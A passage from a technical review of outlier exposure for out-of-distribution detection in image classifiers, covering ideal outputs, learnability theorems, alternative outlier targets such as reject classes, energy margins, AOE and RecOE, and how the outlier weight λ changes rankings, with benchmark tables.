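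Changing λ rescales s1 without altering its ranking of inputs, because $p(i \mid x)$ always rises with the ratio of in-distribution to out-of-distribution density. It can alter the ranking by s3. For example, one input might have equal densities and a class probability of 1, while another has an in-distribution density nine times its out-of-distribution density and a class probability of 0.6. At λ = 0.5 their confidences are 0.70 and 0.57, so the first input ranks higher. At λ = 2 they are 0.40 and 0.51, so the second ranks higher.

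### Ambiguous inputs look like outliers

The ideal network gives a confidence of 0.5 to a photograph that is equally likely to be a cat or a dog, even if the photograph is plainly in-distribution. It gives the same confidence to the input in the middle of the earlier table, which is as likely to be an outlier as not, so no threshold on softmax confidence can separate the two.

The full outputs still differ. The output for the ambiguous photograph has two probabilities of 0.5 and eight of zero, while the output for the possible outlier has one of 0.5 and nine of about 0.056. If at least one class is impossible for the input, the smallest probability in the output equals $(1 - p(i \mid x))/K$, so multiplying it by K gives the probability that the input is an outlier. The cross-entropy score uses some of this information.

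In one case, even the full output cannot distinguish in-distribution inputs from outliers. Bitterwolf and colleagues imagine a classifier that identifies which of K countries issued a one-euro coin. One side of the coin has a national design, and the other is the same for all countries. Half of the training photographs show the common side, with every country equally represented, and the auxiliary outliers are poker chips. The common side contains no information about the country, so the best prediction is 1/K for each country, which is also the training target for poker chips. With 20 countries, the ideal network outputs 5% for every country whether the photograph shows the common side or a poker chip.

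A binary discriminator could easily tell a coin from a chip, and so could a reject-class network scored with s2. If that network distinguished them with 99% confidence, s2 would be about 0.05 for the common side and at most 0.01 for the chip. The images contain the information needed to tell them apart, but the outlier exposure loss does not reward the network for including it in its output.

Exact ties like this must be rare, but the same thing happens in milder form whenever the labels are uncertain. It does less harm if the warning is meant to catch likely mistakes as well as outliers. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, derive the best rule for that purpose. Let a be the cost of accepting a familiar input and misclassifying it, b the cost of rejecting a familiar input, and c the cost of accepting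 an outlier, with the relative frequency of outliers already included in these costs. The rule is to reject x when

$$a\,\big(1 - m(x)\big) + c\,\frac{p_{\text{test}}(x \mid o)}{p(x \mid i)} > b$$

where $p_{\text{test}}(x \mid o)$ is the density of the outliers that the system will actually meet. If only misclassification matters (c = 0), the rule is a threshold on the true class probability. If only outliers matter (a = 0), it is a threshold on the density ratio, as with s1. If both matter, the rule adds the two risks, whereas s3 multiplies the two kinds of confidence.

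The difference can be large enough to reverse the order of two inputs. Suppose the costs are a = 0.3, b = 0.2 and c = 0.5. An ambiguous input with a class probability of 0.4, in a region with no outliers, has a total of 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. This is below b, so the rule accepts it. An input whose class is certain, in a region where outliers are half as dense as familiar inputs, has a total of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. This is above b, so the rule rejects it. With ten classes, λ = 1 and test outliers like the auxiliary ones, the two inputs have confidences of 0.40 and 0.70 after outlier exposure. Any confidence threshold that rejects the second input therefore also rejects the first, which the rule accepts.

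Narasimhan and colleagues also show that a plain classifier's confidence can be entirely uninformative about unknown classes. If the K known classes are equally likely for some inputs, the confidence on those inputs is 1/K no matter how probable the unknown class is. The coin example shows that training on outliers doesn't fix this.

### Where there are no training data

The formula for $p(i \mid x)$ is defined only where at least one of the two densities is positive. Where both are zero, it becomes 0/0, and every output is equally good because such inputs contribute nothing to the loss. Bitterwolf and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the auxiliary outliers cover the whole space of possible inputs, which no collection of photographs does. When a network gives low confidence to a kind of outlier missing from both datasets, it has generalised from the outliers it saw, and the theorem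 doesn't guarantee that it will.

Training on outliers that could in theory be any image isn't enough either. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained a discriminator to separate CIFAR-10 from uniform noise, in which every pixel is random. Noise has a positive density at every possible image, so the ideal score is defined everywhere and ranks images by their in-distribution density. The discriminator reached an AUROC of 100% on new noise but averaged 45.9% on seven other test sets, which is worse than guessing. It scored 71% on house numbers and 35% on classrooms. Random pixels practically never form anything like a photograph, so the training had almost no influence on how the discriminator treated photographs.

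The same experiments included a variational autoencoder, a model that estimates the density of images directly. It has the same ideal ranking as the discriminator, but it scored 21% on house numbers and 83% on classrooms. Two methods with the same ideal ranking can therefore behave in opposite ways on inputs unlike their training data.

The theorem also assumes infinite data and perfect optimisation. Bitterwolf and colleagues warn that convergence to the ideal output can be arbitrarily slow. In a finite dataset, most photographs appear once, with one label, so a network that memorised them all would reach the lowest training loss by giving every labelled image a confidence of 100% and every outlier a confidence of 1/K. The intermediate values in the formula arise only if the network gives similar outputs for similar inputs, which depends on its architecture and training.

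Accuracy helps show how far real networks depart from the ideal. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) compares two CIFAR-10 classifiers, one trained with natural images as auxiliary outliers. Outlier exposure reduced accuracy by over 10% on inputs with covariate shift, although an ideal network would still rank the same class highest. The paper attributes the drop to the training itself, which pushes the network to be highly uncertain about the label over a large set of inputs. Blurred or restyled images of known classes may fall among those inputs, or in regions where the loss sets no target.

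### When outside data provably help

Without assumptions about the outliers, no method is guaranteed to detect them. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) studies learners that see only in-distribution data. It calls the task learnable if some algorithm's error approaches the best achievable as the data grow, at a rate that holds for every allowed pair of in-distribution and outlier sources. The task is not learnable if every pair is allowed, because the two sources may overlap, and the best decision in the overlap then depends on outliers that the learner has never seen.

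Fang and colleagues prove that, even when in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs don't overlap, the task is learnable for detectors built from fully connected networks only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are $256^{3072}$ possible CIFAR-sized images, so meeting it gives little reassurance in practice.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, use a weaker standard of learnability that lets the amount of data needed vary from case to case. Even by this standard, detection isn't always learnable when the sources of training data and outliers don't overlap, because outliers could occupy any gap between the training examples. It is learnable if the two sources are at least a known distance apart, because the learner can accept everything within that distance of a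 training example and reject the rest. It is also learnable if the sources don't overlap and the density of either one varies smoothly, at no more than a known rate.

These results leave auxiliary outliers out. Wang, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Augment Distributions for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, prove a bound for outlier exposure itself. Let $R_{\text{in}}$, $R_{\text{aux}}$ and $R_{\text{test}}$ be the expected losses on in-distribution data, auxiliary outliers and test outliers. For a network $\hat{w}$ trained on n labelled examples and m outliers, with high probability,

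$$R_{\text{in}}(\hat{w}) + \lambda R_{\text{test}}(\hat{w}) \;\le\; \min_{w}\big[R_{\text{in}}(w) + \lambda R_{\text{aux}}(w)\big] + \lambda L\, W + O\!\left(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\right) + O\!\left(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{m}}\right)$$

The Wasserstein distance W is the smallest average distance the auxiliary outliers would have to move for their distribution to match that of the test outliers. L limits how quickly the outlier loss can change with the input. More data from the same sources would shrink the last two terms but not $\lambda L W$.

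The bound requires both losses to have an upper limit, but the outlier loss has none unless something restricts the logits. L may also be enormous for a deep network, which makes the guarantee very weak. Because it is an upper bound, a larger distance weakens the guarantee but doesn't prove that detection gets worse. The bound still led to a useful method, in which Wang and colleagues trained on the worst-case outliers within a set distance of the auxiliary ones. On CIFAR-100, the average FPR95 (the share of outliers accepted) fell from 43.1% to 29.7%.

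*Out-Of-Distribution Detection with Diversification (Provably)* (Yao, Han and colleagues, 2024) examines how the variety of auxiliary outliers affects detection. Many detectors can be perfect on a given set of auxiliary outliers, and some of them will fail on other outliers. Adding new categories of outliers rules out some of these detectors and never adds any, so the error of the worst remaining detector cannot rise. The argument assumes that the auxiliary outliers are a subset of those the system will meet, and that some detector handles all of them well. It also compares upper bounds on the error, so it doesn't prove that a more varied set gives a better detector in any particular case.

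The strongest guarantee applies to a binary discriminator, not to the uniform-output loss. *Bridging Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (Lau, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) starts from the danger that a discriminator trained on only normal examples and known anomalies can class a new kind of anomaly as normal. Suppose the normal examples are healthy patients and the known anomalies are patients with high blood pressure. Very low blood pressure is rare among the healthy patients but even rarer among the known anomalies, so the discriminator classes it as normal. If its density is 0.01 among the healthy patients and 0.0001 among the known anomalies, the ratio is 100 to 1 in favour of "normal".

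To fix this, they add synthetic anomalies drawn uniformly from the whole input space. If these make up half of the anomalies and have a density of 1, the anomaly density at low blood pressure rises to about 0.5, and the ratio drops to 0.02. The synthetic anomalies also smooth the function the network must learn. Without them, the ideal output jumps from one extreme to the other wherever normal data and known anomalies meet with no gap, and no continuous function can follow that jump closely.

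With the synthetic anomalies included, Lau and colleagues prove that the error of a suitable neural network approaches the lowest possible error at the best rate any method could achieve, up to a logarithmic factor. They make these assumptions:

- The inputs lie in a box, with every coordinate between 0 and 1.
- The densities of normal data and known anomalies are smooth.
- Inputs for which the ideal discriminator is nearly undecided are rare (the Tsybakov noise condition).
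- The anomalies to be detected follow the training mixture of known and uniform synthetic ones.

Adding synthetic anomalies also improved detection in their experiments on five real datasets. The guarantee is much less useful for photographs, because rates of this kind generally become very slow as the number of dimensions grows, and a CIFAR image has 3,072. Uniform anomalies in pixel space are also the same random noise from which Bitterwolf's discriminator learned almost nothing about real images.

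## Is a uniform output the best target for outliers?

A uniform output is a sound default, but there is little evidence that it is the best target. Researchers have also trained networks to assign outliers to an extra class, to give them low logits or short feature vectors, or to keep part of the original prediction. With the same architecture and data, networks trained with most of these targets detect outliers about equally well. Two papers from 2026 report improvements over the uniform target, though the gains may not come from the target itself.

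### An extra output

A classifier with a reject class has K + 1 logits, and softmax runs over all of them. If $\tilde p$ denotes the resulting probabilities, training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{in}}}\big[-\log \tilde p(y \mid x)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_{\text{out}}}\big[-\log \tilde p(K+1 \mid x')\big]$$

With a reject class, the network can put its probability on "none of these" instead of spreading it over classes to which the outlier doesn't belong. An update on an outlier raises the reject logit and lowers every other logit in proportion to that class's probability. An update toward the uniform target would instead raise the logits of unlikely classes.

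Object detectors routinely use a reject class for background. Dhamija and colleagues describe a forerunner from 1990, a digit recogniser with an extra constant in the softmax denominator, which acts like a reject output with a fixed logit. They object that a reject class forces all outliers into one region of feature space, even those that closely resemble different known classes. They trained a digit network with only two features, using Latin letters as the reject class. Most Devanagari test characters landed in the reject region, but many overlapped with the digits, and some received high probabilities for a digit.

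A separate in-or-out head avoids making the reject output compete with the classes. It is one extra logit, which a sigmoid function turns into a probability $d(x)$ that the input is in-distribution. The K class logits keep their own softmax. Bitterwolf and colleagues train both parts together by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_{D_{\text{in}}}\big[-\log p(y \mid x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{D_{\text{in}}}\big[-\log d(x)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{D_{\text{out}}}\big[-\log(1-d(x'))\big]$$

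No term constrains the class probabilities on outliers, so the network may still classify a school bus as a truck with 99% confidence. The detector therefore has to use $d(x)$, either alone or multiplied by the class confidence. The second term needs no labels, so the head can learn from unlabelled in-distribution images. When only 10% of the in-distribution training images had labels, this method worked better than outlier exposure.

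### Low logits and short features

Softmax ignores the overall level of the logits, and Liu and colleagues put that unused freedom to work. They define the energy of an input as

$$E(x) = -\log\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{f_i(x)}$$

which is their logit-based score with the sign reversed, so familiar inputs should have low energy. They add two squared hinge terms to the classification loss:

$$\lambda\Big(\mathbb{E}_{D_{\text{in}}}\big[\max(0,\,E(x)-m_{\text{in}})^2\big] + \mathbb{E}_{D_{\text{out}}}\big[\max(0,\,m_{\text{out}}-E(x'))^2\big]\Big)$$

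The first term penalises in-distribution inputs with energy above $m_{\text{in}}$, and the second penalises outliers with energy below $m_{\text{out}}$. Adding the same constant to every logit changes the energy but not the class probabilities, so in principle the network can satisfy both terms without changing any prediction. Liu and colleagues also tried a single margin on the difference between the two energies, but the energies themselves did not settle.

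In this loss, $m_{\text{in}}$ should be the lower margin. Liu and colleagues list candidate values of −3 to −7 for $m_{\text{in}}$ and −15 to −27 for $m_{\text{out}}$. These appear to be swapped, because an energy of −10 would satisfy both terms with the values as listed.

The detector must also use energy as its score. An outlier with logits of 4, 1, 0 and −1 has an energy of −4.07. If $m_{\text{out}}$ is −5, this outlier incurs no penalty, even though its softmax confidence is 93%.

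Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a CIFAR-10 network for ten epochs with λ = 0.1 and measured an average FPR95 (here, the share of outliers accepted) of 3.3%, against 8.5% for outlier exposure. On CIFAR-100, their average was 10.6 percentage points lower than that of outlier exposure. Their six test sets contained textures, scenes and house numbers, but neither CIFAR dataset was used as a near outlier for the other. When Bitterwolf and colleagues tested the published networks on a harder selection of outliers, the advantage mostly disappeared. On CIFAR-10, the average was 9.0% for energy fine-tuning and 8.3% for outlier exposure. On CIFAR-100, the averages were 33.0% and 34.9%, respectively.

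Dhamija and colleagues focused on the feature vector F(x), which their uniform-target network had mostly learned to shrink for outliers. But short features are not the only way to make the logits equal. A long feature vector perpendicular to the weights of every class does the same, and a small shift could then produce a confident prediction. Their objectosphere loss adds a penalty on length to the uniform-target loss:

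$$\beta\Big(\mathbb{E}_{D_{\text{in}}}\big[\max(0,\,\xi-\lVert F(x)\rVert)^2\big] + \mathbb{E}_{D_{\text{out}}}\big[\lVert F(x')\rVert^2\big]\Big)$$

Known inputs must have feature vectors of length at least ξ, and outliers should have feature vectors of length zero. If the last layer has no constant terms, only the zero vector minimises the loss on an outlier. In the two-feature network, the average length for digits was 77, up from 50 with the uniform target, while the average for Devanagari characters stayed near 2.

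The table gives the share of known inputs that the network accepted and classified correctly when the threshold let through 1% of test outliers:

| Known inputs | Test outliers | No outliers in training | Reject class | Uniform target | Objectosphere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Devanagari | 8% | 75% | 96% | 97% |
| Digits | Typeface letters | 50% | 91% | 95% | 96% |
| CIFAR-10 | Half of CIFAR-100 | 23% | 34% | 35% | 36% |
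| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 46% | 48% | 43% | 51% |

The reject class is clearly worse only in the network with two features. The CIFAR-10 network had 1,024 features, which leaves far more room for different kinds of outliers, and its reject class roughly matched the uniform target on one test and beat it on the other. Multiplying the softmax confidence by the feature length raised the objectosphere results on CIFAR-10 to 43% and 55%. The objectosphere loss adds two settings, β and ξ, which Dhamija and colleagues suggest choosing by training on some of the outlier classes and testing on the rest.

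### Dirichlet targets

Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks*, wanted to distinguish an ambiguous known input from an outlier, which uniform targets cannot always do. Their network predicts a Dirichlet distribution, which assigns a density to every possible set of K class probabilities. It has K positive parameters. Their proportions determine the average class probabilities, and their sum determines how tightly the density concentrates around that average. Setting each parameter to $\alpha_k(x) = e^{f_k(x)}$ makes the average equal to the ordinary softmax output. With an outlier weight added, the loss is

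$$\mathbb{E}_{D_{\text{in}}}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathrm{Dir}(\hat\alpha_y)\,\|\,\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha(x))\big)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{D_{\text{out}}}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathrm{Dir}(1,\dots,1)\,\|\,\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha(x'))\big)\big]$$

The target for a labelled example, $\hat\alpha_y$, has a large sum and puts nearly all of it on the correct class. The target for an outlier is flat, so every set of class probabilities is equally plausible. A network meets the outlier target by setting every logit to zero, which makes the output uniform and also fixes the energy.

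With two classes, the Dirichlet parameters (50, 50) and (1, 1) both give each class an average probability of 50%. The first pair describes an input known to be equally likely to belong to either class, and the second an input about which nothing is known. In principle, this separates the shared side of a euro coin, which is ambiguous between classes, from a poker chip, which belongs to none of them.

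The loss doesn't quite achieve this when labels conflict. Suppose the same image appears equally often with the targets (99, 1) and (1, 99). The single Dirichlet that best fits both has parameters of about 0.2 each, even lower than the 1 assigned to outliers. Malinin and Gales later reversed the order of the two distributions in the KL divergence, which changes the best fit in this example to (50, 50).

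### The same training with different losses

Results from separate papers mix the effect of the target with differences in networks, data and training time. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore compared several targets with the same 40-layer network, 100 epochs of training, λ = 1 and about nine million OpenImages photographs as auxiliary outliers. Energy is an exception, because they fine-tuned an ordinary classifier for ten epochs instead of training it with outliers from the start. The last column averages five settings: each CIFAR set with OpenImages and with the 80 Million Tiny Images, and a nine-class version of ImageNet with its leftover classes as outliers. The values are average FPR95:

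| Training and score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Five settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outliers, softmax confidence | 53.0% | 67.6% | 60.8% |
| Uniform target, softmax confidence | 15.2% | 35.0% | 19.5% |
| Energy margins, energy | 18.6% | 35.9% | not available |
| Reject class, reject probability | 18.8% | 31.1% | 19.3% |
| Reject class, highest known class | 16.5% | 33.3% | 19.6% |
| In-or-out head alone | 19.6% | 31.9% | 18.9% |
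| In-or-out head times class confidence | 16.0% | 33.0% | 18.4% |

Whether a network trains on outliers matters far more than which of these losses it uses. The uniform target is best on CIFAR-10 and second worst of the trained variants on CIFAR-100. The best and worst averages over five settings differ by only about one percentage point, and no entry includes an estimate of how much it varies between training runs. Accuracy is also similar across the losses, except that energy fine-tuning lowered it on CIFAR-100 from 77.2% to 73.5%.

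The two methods differ more on individual test sets than on average. The CIFAR-100 network accepted 12% of house numbers with the reject probability, compared with 47% with the uniform target. The reject probability has the better average only because of this test set. Without it, the uniform target would average 32.6% and the reject probability 35.1%.

On near outliers, the choice of score can matter more than the choice of loss. The reject-class network for CIFAR-10 accepted 72% of CIFAR-100 images when scored by its reject probability, but 55% when scored by its highest known-class probability. The network trained toward a uniform output accepted 54%. With CIFAR-100 as the training set and CIFAR-10 as the outliers, every method in the table that trained on outliers, whatever its target, did worse than the ordinary classifier, which accepted 81%.

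### Why sharing features helps

Bitterwolf and colleagues also trained the in-or-out discriminator as a separate network. Its average FPR95 on CIFAR-10 was 23.5%, compared with 19.6% for a head that shared features with the classifier. They then multiplied the separate discriminator's output by an ordinary classifier's confidence, with the correction for 1/K that outlier exposure makes implicitly. This gave 21.4% on CIFAR-10 and 41.9% on CIFAR-100, compared with 16.1% and 33.1% for the shared version.

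A discriminator that only has to separate two image collections can use any difference between them, including superficial ones. If it shares features with a classifier that must tell cats from dogs, those features have to represent what the pictures show, which is more likely to help with new outliers. Sharing could also help the classifier by giving outliers different features from known images.

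Another experiment suggests that most of the benefit comes from the better discriminator. Bitterwolf and colleagues combined the shared discriminator with the confidence of a separately trained ordinary classifier and got 16.0% on CIFAR-10 and 33.4% on CIFAR-100, almost the same as when both parts came from the shared network.

The classifier sometimes became better at detecting outliers too. On CIFAR-10, the shared classifier's confidence had an FPR95 of 29.3%, compared with 53.0% after ordinary training, even though no loss term lowered its confidence on outliers. On CIFAR-100, the two figures were nearly the same, at 67.2% and 67.6%. Training with a uniform target or a reject class gets the benefit of sharing automatically, because the same network classifies inputs and detects outliers.

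### Keeping the resemblance to known classes

To keep the information about which classes an outlier resembles, Wan and colleagues build the target from the network's own prediction. Their method, Adaptive Confidence Outlier Exposure (AOE), divides the logits by a temperature T, which flattens the prediction but keeps the order of the classes:

$$q_T(x') = \mathrm{softmax}\big(f(x')/T\big)$$

The outlier term then becomes

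$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_{\text{out}}}\Big[D\big(q_T(x'),\,u\big) + D\big(p(x'),\,q_T(x')\big)\Big]$$

where u is the uniform output and D measures the difference between two distributions, for example by KL divergence. The first part draws the softened prediction towards uniform, and the second draws the actual prediction towards the softened one. Training adjusts T along with the network, within a range of 1 to 10, and the detector doesn't use it.

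For the outlier with logits of 4, 1, 0 and −1, a temperature of 2 gives a target of 69%, 15%, 9% and 6%. With this target held fixed, the gradient on the first logit is 0.24, compared with 0.68 for a uniform target. The next update calculates a new, flatter target from the new logits. As long as T stays above 1, only a uniform output matches its own softened version. For a single outlier, AOE therefore pushes the output in the same direction as a uniform target but more gently, and the output continues to show which classes the outlier resembles only because training stops or other examples counteract the push.

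Wan and colleagues tested two versions. In joint training, one combined loss adjusts both T and the network. Alternating training first adjusts T to make the softened prediction more uniform, then trains the network to match that prediction. A higher temperature always gives a more uniform prediction, so fully optimizing T in the alternating version would always raise it to the highest value allowed. At T = 10, the target in the example is 33%, 25%, 22% and 20%, which preserves little of the resemblance.

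The experiments used an 18-layer network trained for 100 epochs. These are the results for joint training:

| In-distribution data | Test outliers | FPR95, uniform target | FPR95, AOE | AUROC, uniform target | AUROC, AOE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | near | 19.8% | 17.4% | 94.8% | 95.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | far | 13.1% | 10.6% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | near | 30.7% | 30.1% | 88.3% | 88.3% |
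| CIFAR-100 | far | 54.8% | 46.1% | 81.4% | 86.0% |
| ImageNet-200 | near | 52.6% | 50.8% | 84.5% | 85.6% |
| ImageNet-200 | far | 35.2% | 33.1% | 88.2% | 89.2% |

AOE improved most of these averages, and it also helped when Wan and colleagues added it to three other variants of outlier exposure. The gains in their abstract are slightly larger in two cases because Wan and colleagues used the better of the two versions each time. On far outliers for ImageNet-200, AOE still had a lower AUROC than an ordinary classifier, which reached 90.1%.

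The largest gain, on far outliers for CIFAR-100, comes mainly from house numbers, where the FPR95 fell from 52% to 25%. On digits, textures and scenes, the FPR95 fell by only two to four points. The gain also depends on the network. With a Wide Residual Network, the average FPR95 for far outliers fell only from 36.3% to 35.0%.

Random soft labels also helped, even though they contain no information about what an outlier resembles. They reduced the CIFAR-100 far average from 54.8% to 50.2%, about half of AOE's improvement. On CIFAR-10 they helped slightly with near outliers but not with far ones. Preserving resemblance may contribute something, but part of the gain seems to come from departing from the uniform target. Comparing AOE with plain outlier exposure at several lower values of λ would help show how much of the gain comes from a weaker push toward uniform outputs.

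Wan and colleagues say the advantage shrinks when the auxiliary outliers have little in common with the known classes, because the softened targets are then close to uniform anyway. For example, an apron received a nearly even distribution over the CIFAR-10 classes, whereas the distribution for the school bus gave more weight to "truck".

### The theoretical case against uniform targets

Wan and colleagues also offer a proof that uniform targets are suboptimal. They define the separation Δ as the average confidence on in-distribution inputs minus the average confidence on outliers. Let $\mu_{\text{in}}$ and $\mu_{\text{out}}$ be the average gaps between the two highest logits in each group, and $v^2$ the variance of that gap among outliers. Apart from a remainder, their bound is

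$$\Delta \le \frac{1}{1+e^{-\mu_{\text{in}}}} - g(\mu_{\text{out}}) - \frac{1}{2}g'(\mu_{\text{out}})\,v^2, \qquad g(t)=\frac{1}{1+(K-1)e^{-t}}$$

They interpret it as a trade-off. Reducing the outliers' gaps helps at first, but too much reduction supposedly makes the last term harmful.

The bound doesn't support this. It is an upper bound, so a smaller value doesn't prove that the actual separation is smaller. It is also highest when the output on outliers is uniform, because $\mu_{\text{out}}$ and $v^2$ are then both zero, which makes the last term vanish and gives $g$ its lowest value, 1/K. With ten classes and $\mu_{\text{in}} = 5$, the bound is 0.89 for uniform outputs on outliers and 0.42 if the outliers have an average gap of 2 with a variance of 1.

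No output can have a softmax confidence below 1/K. By the definition of Δ alone, uniform outputs on outliers therefore give the largest possible separation for a given average confidence on known inputs. A uniform target can still lower confidence on known inputs or generalise badly to new outliers, but the theorem covers neither problem.

A second proof concerns how closely the softened targets match an outlier's "true" relation to the classes. Wan and colleagues model this true relation as the network's prediction with a little random noise in the logits, so a target based on that prediction is closer to the true relation than a uniform target is. The proof therefore assumes that the network is already right about which classes the outlier resembles and how strongly.

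The controlled comparison also gives some reason to doubt that it helps to preserve the relative probabilities of the known classes on outliers. In an ideal network, a reject class, an in-or-out head and energy margins all preserve them. These methods had no consistent advantage over the uniform target, which compresses the differences between those probabilities.

### Subspaces instead of outputs

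Shen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, set no target for the class probabilities on outliers. Their method, RecOE, learns two low-dimensional subspaces of the feature space, one for in-distribution data and one for auxiliary outliers. It projects a feature vector onto each subspace and measures what the projection loses. If the columns of $U_j$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span subspace j, and $z_j$ is the feature vector scaled to length one and centred on that group's average, the reconstruction error is

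$$E_j(x) = \lVert z_j - U_jU_j^{\top}z_j\rVert^2$$

The loss on an outlier is

$$E_{\text{aux}}(x') + \max\big(0,\,m-E_{\text{in}}(x')\big)$$

so the outlier should fit its own subspace well and miss the other by at least a margin m. In-distribution inputs have the mirror-image loss, alongside the usual classification loss, and a further penalty keeps the two subspaces from overlapping. The detector uses the score $E_{\text{aux}}(x) - E_{\text{in}}(x)$, which is high for familiar inputs.

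On CIFAR-10, RecOE reduced the average FPR95 on test sets of textures and scenes to 4.4%, from 13.8% with outlier exposure. On ImageNet with all 1,000 classes, the average FPR95 fell from 61.9% to 36.3% and the AUROC rose from 81.6% to 91.1%, while accuracy stayed near 76%. These gains are much larger than those of AOE. RecOE also did better on near outliers for ImageNet, with an FPR95 of 41.2%, compared with 63.3% for the best competing method. On far outliers, the post-hoc score Mahalanobis++ was better, at 27.9% compared with 31.5% for RecOE.

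The comparison changes the score as well as the training loss, and much of the gain appears to come from the score. When Shen and colleagues froze the pretrained ImageNet network and trained only the two subspaces, the FPR95 was 46.8%, compared with 61.9% for a fully fine-tuned network scored by softmax confidence. Each epoch took about a tenth as long as in full RecOE. Fine-tuning the network as well lowered the FPR95 by about ten more points.

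RecOE did less well when 100 standard ImageNet classes served as in-distribution data and 800 others as auxiliary outliers. It lowered the false positive rate at the usual threshold (FPR95) from 69.2% to 63.6%, but it ranked inputs less accurately overall, with AUROC falling from 85.8% to 80.8%.

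## How should the outlier weight be chosen?

With the uniform-output loss, an outlier weight λ between 0.5 and 1 is a reasonable starting point. No value is best for every kind of outlier, because a higher λ makes the network better at rejecting inputs that resemble the auxiliary outliers but can make near outliers harder to detect. Choosing λ therefore requires separate validation outliers, from neither the auxiliary nor the test data.

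### Settings that change the effective weight

A higher λ lowers confidence on outliers faster, but also on any known images that the network processes in a similar way. The same λ can mean different things in different programs, for three reasons:

- **Averaging.** Averaging the loss over a mixed batch multiplies λ by the ratio of outliers to labelled images. Bitterwolf and colleagues avoided this by averaging each batch separately. Their outlier batches were twice as large as the labelled ones, so a joint average would have doubled the weight.
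- **Scale of the loss.** Liu and colleagues used λ = 0.1 for their energy margins, but those terms are squared. An outlier whose energy is 10 below its margin adds 0.1 × 100 = 10 to the loss, far more than a typical uniform-output term.
- **Length of training.** The ideal output depends on λ alone, but a short fine-tuning run stops well before reaching it. Ten epochs at a learning rate of 0.001 add up to about a thousandth of the total step size of 100 epochs at 0.1. Over such a short run, doubling λ has much the same effect on outliers as training for twice as long.

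A value of λ found for training from scratch may therefore be wrong for fine-tuning, even with the same network and data.

### Values in use

Hendrycks and colleagues used an outlier weight of 0.5 for images and 1.0 for text. They fixed both values early in their experiments, with the help of validation outliers, and chose them so that accuracy barely changed. For images, the validation outliers can be made without collecting new data. They were uniform noise and in-distribution images that had been blended, scrambled, altered with speckle noise, or given shifted, reordered or inverted colour channels.

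Bitterwolf and colleagues used an outlier weight of 1.0 throughout their main comparison. A single fixed weight is still common in recent work. *Logit Mixture Outlier Exposure for Fine-grained Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) has one coefficient, β. *Medix* (2025) selects likely outliers from unlabelled data, then gives equal weight to the detector's losses on known inputs and on the selected outliers.

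### How λ changes the ranking

A new threshold cannot undo the effect of λ, because λ changes the order of the inputs as well as the level of their scores. Let r be the density of auxiliary outliers at an input divided by the density of in-distribution data, and m the probability of the most likely class. The ideal softmax confidence is then

$$\frac{1}{K} + \frac{m - 1/K}{1+\lambda r}$$

Suppose there are ten classes. Input A clearly fits one class (m = 0.95) but is as likely under the auxiliary outliers as under the training data (r = 1). Input B is more ambiguous (m = 0.55) but looks much more like the training data (r = 0.2).

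| | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence on A | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Confidence on B | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.42 |

The order reverses at λ ≈ 1.43. As λ approaches zero, the ranking depends only on the classifier's certainty m. As λ grows, the ranking approaches the one given by $(m - 1/K)/r$, so resemblance to the auxiliary outliers matters more, but the ranking still depends on m.

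A reject class lets one change this balance after training. The ideal reject probability is $\lambda r/(1+\lambda r)$, which one can solve for r, and the proportions among the known classes give m. One can then compute the score for any other λ without retraining. A network trained towards uniform outputs mixes r and m in the same K probabilities, so changing λ usually requires retraining. Even with a reject class, the λ used in training affects what the network learns, and the new score is only as good as the estimates of r and m.

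### The ablation from 0.1 to 2

Bitterwolf and colleagues trained networks with five values of λ, using OpenImages photographs as auxiliary outliers. FPR95 here is the share of outliers accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of in-distribution images. The mean excludes "Training source", which refers to new OpenImages pictures.

| Known classes | λ | Accuracy | Mean FPR95 | House numbers | The other CIFAR set | Training source |
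|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 95.4% | 14.3% | 13.3% | 48.4% | 12.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 95.3% | 16.2% | 19.6% | 51.8% | 7.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 95.3% | 16.0% | 16.2% | 53.1% | 4.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 95.1% | 15.2% | 9.6% | 54.1% | 3.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 95.2% | 16.0% | 12.9% | 56.0% | 1.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.1 | 77.3% | 52.4% | 70.3% | 82.4% | 17.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.25 | 77.0% | 46.4% | 60.7% | 83.0% | 6.0% |
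| CIFAR-100 | 0.5 | 77.2% | 36.4% | 53.1% | 82.9% | 4.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 1 | 77.2% | 35.0% | 47.4% | 84.6% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2 | 77.0% | 33.3% | 37.0% | 83.3% | 0.9% |

On CIFAR-10, as λ rises, the network gets steadily better at rejecting new pictures from the training source but steadily worse at rejecting CIFAR-100 images, and the mean hides both trends. The second trend is unlikely to be chance, because the rise across the table is 7.6 percentage points, while the standard deviation on CIFAR-100 images over five runs with λ = 1 was 0.6 points. The results on house numbers go up and down without a clear pattern, and their standard deviation was 1.8 points.

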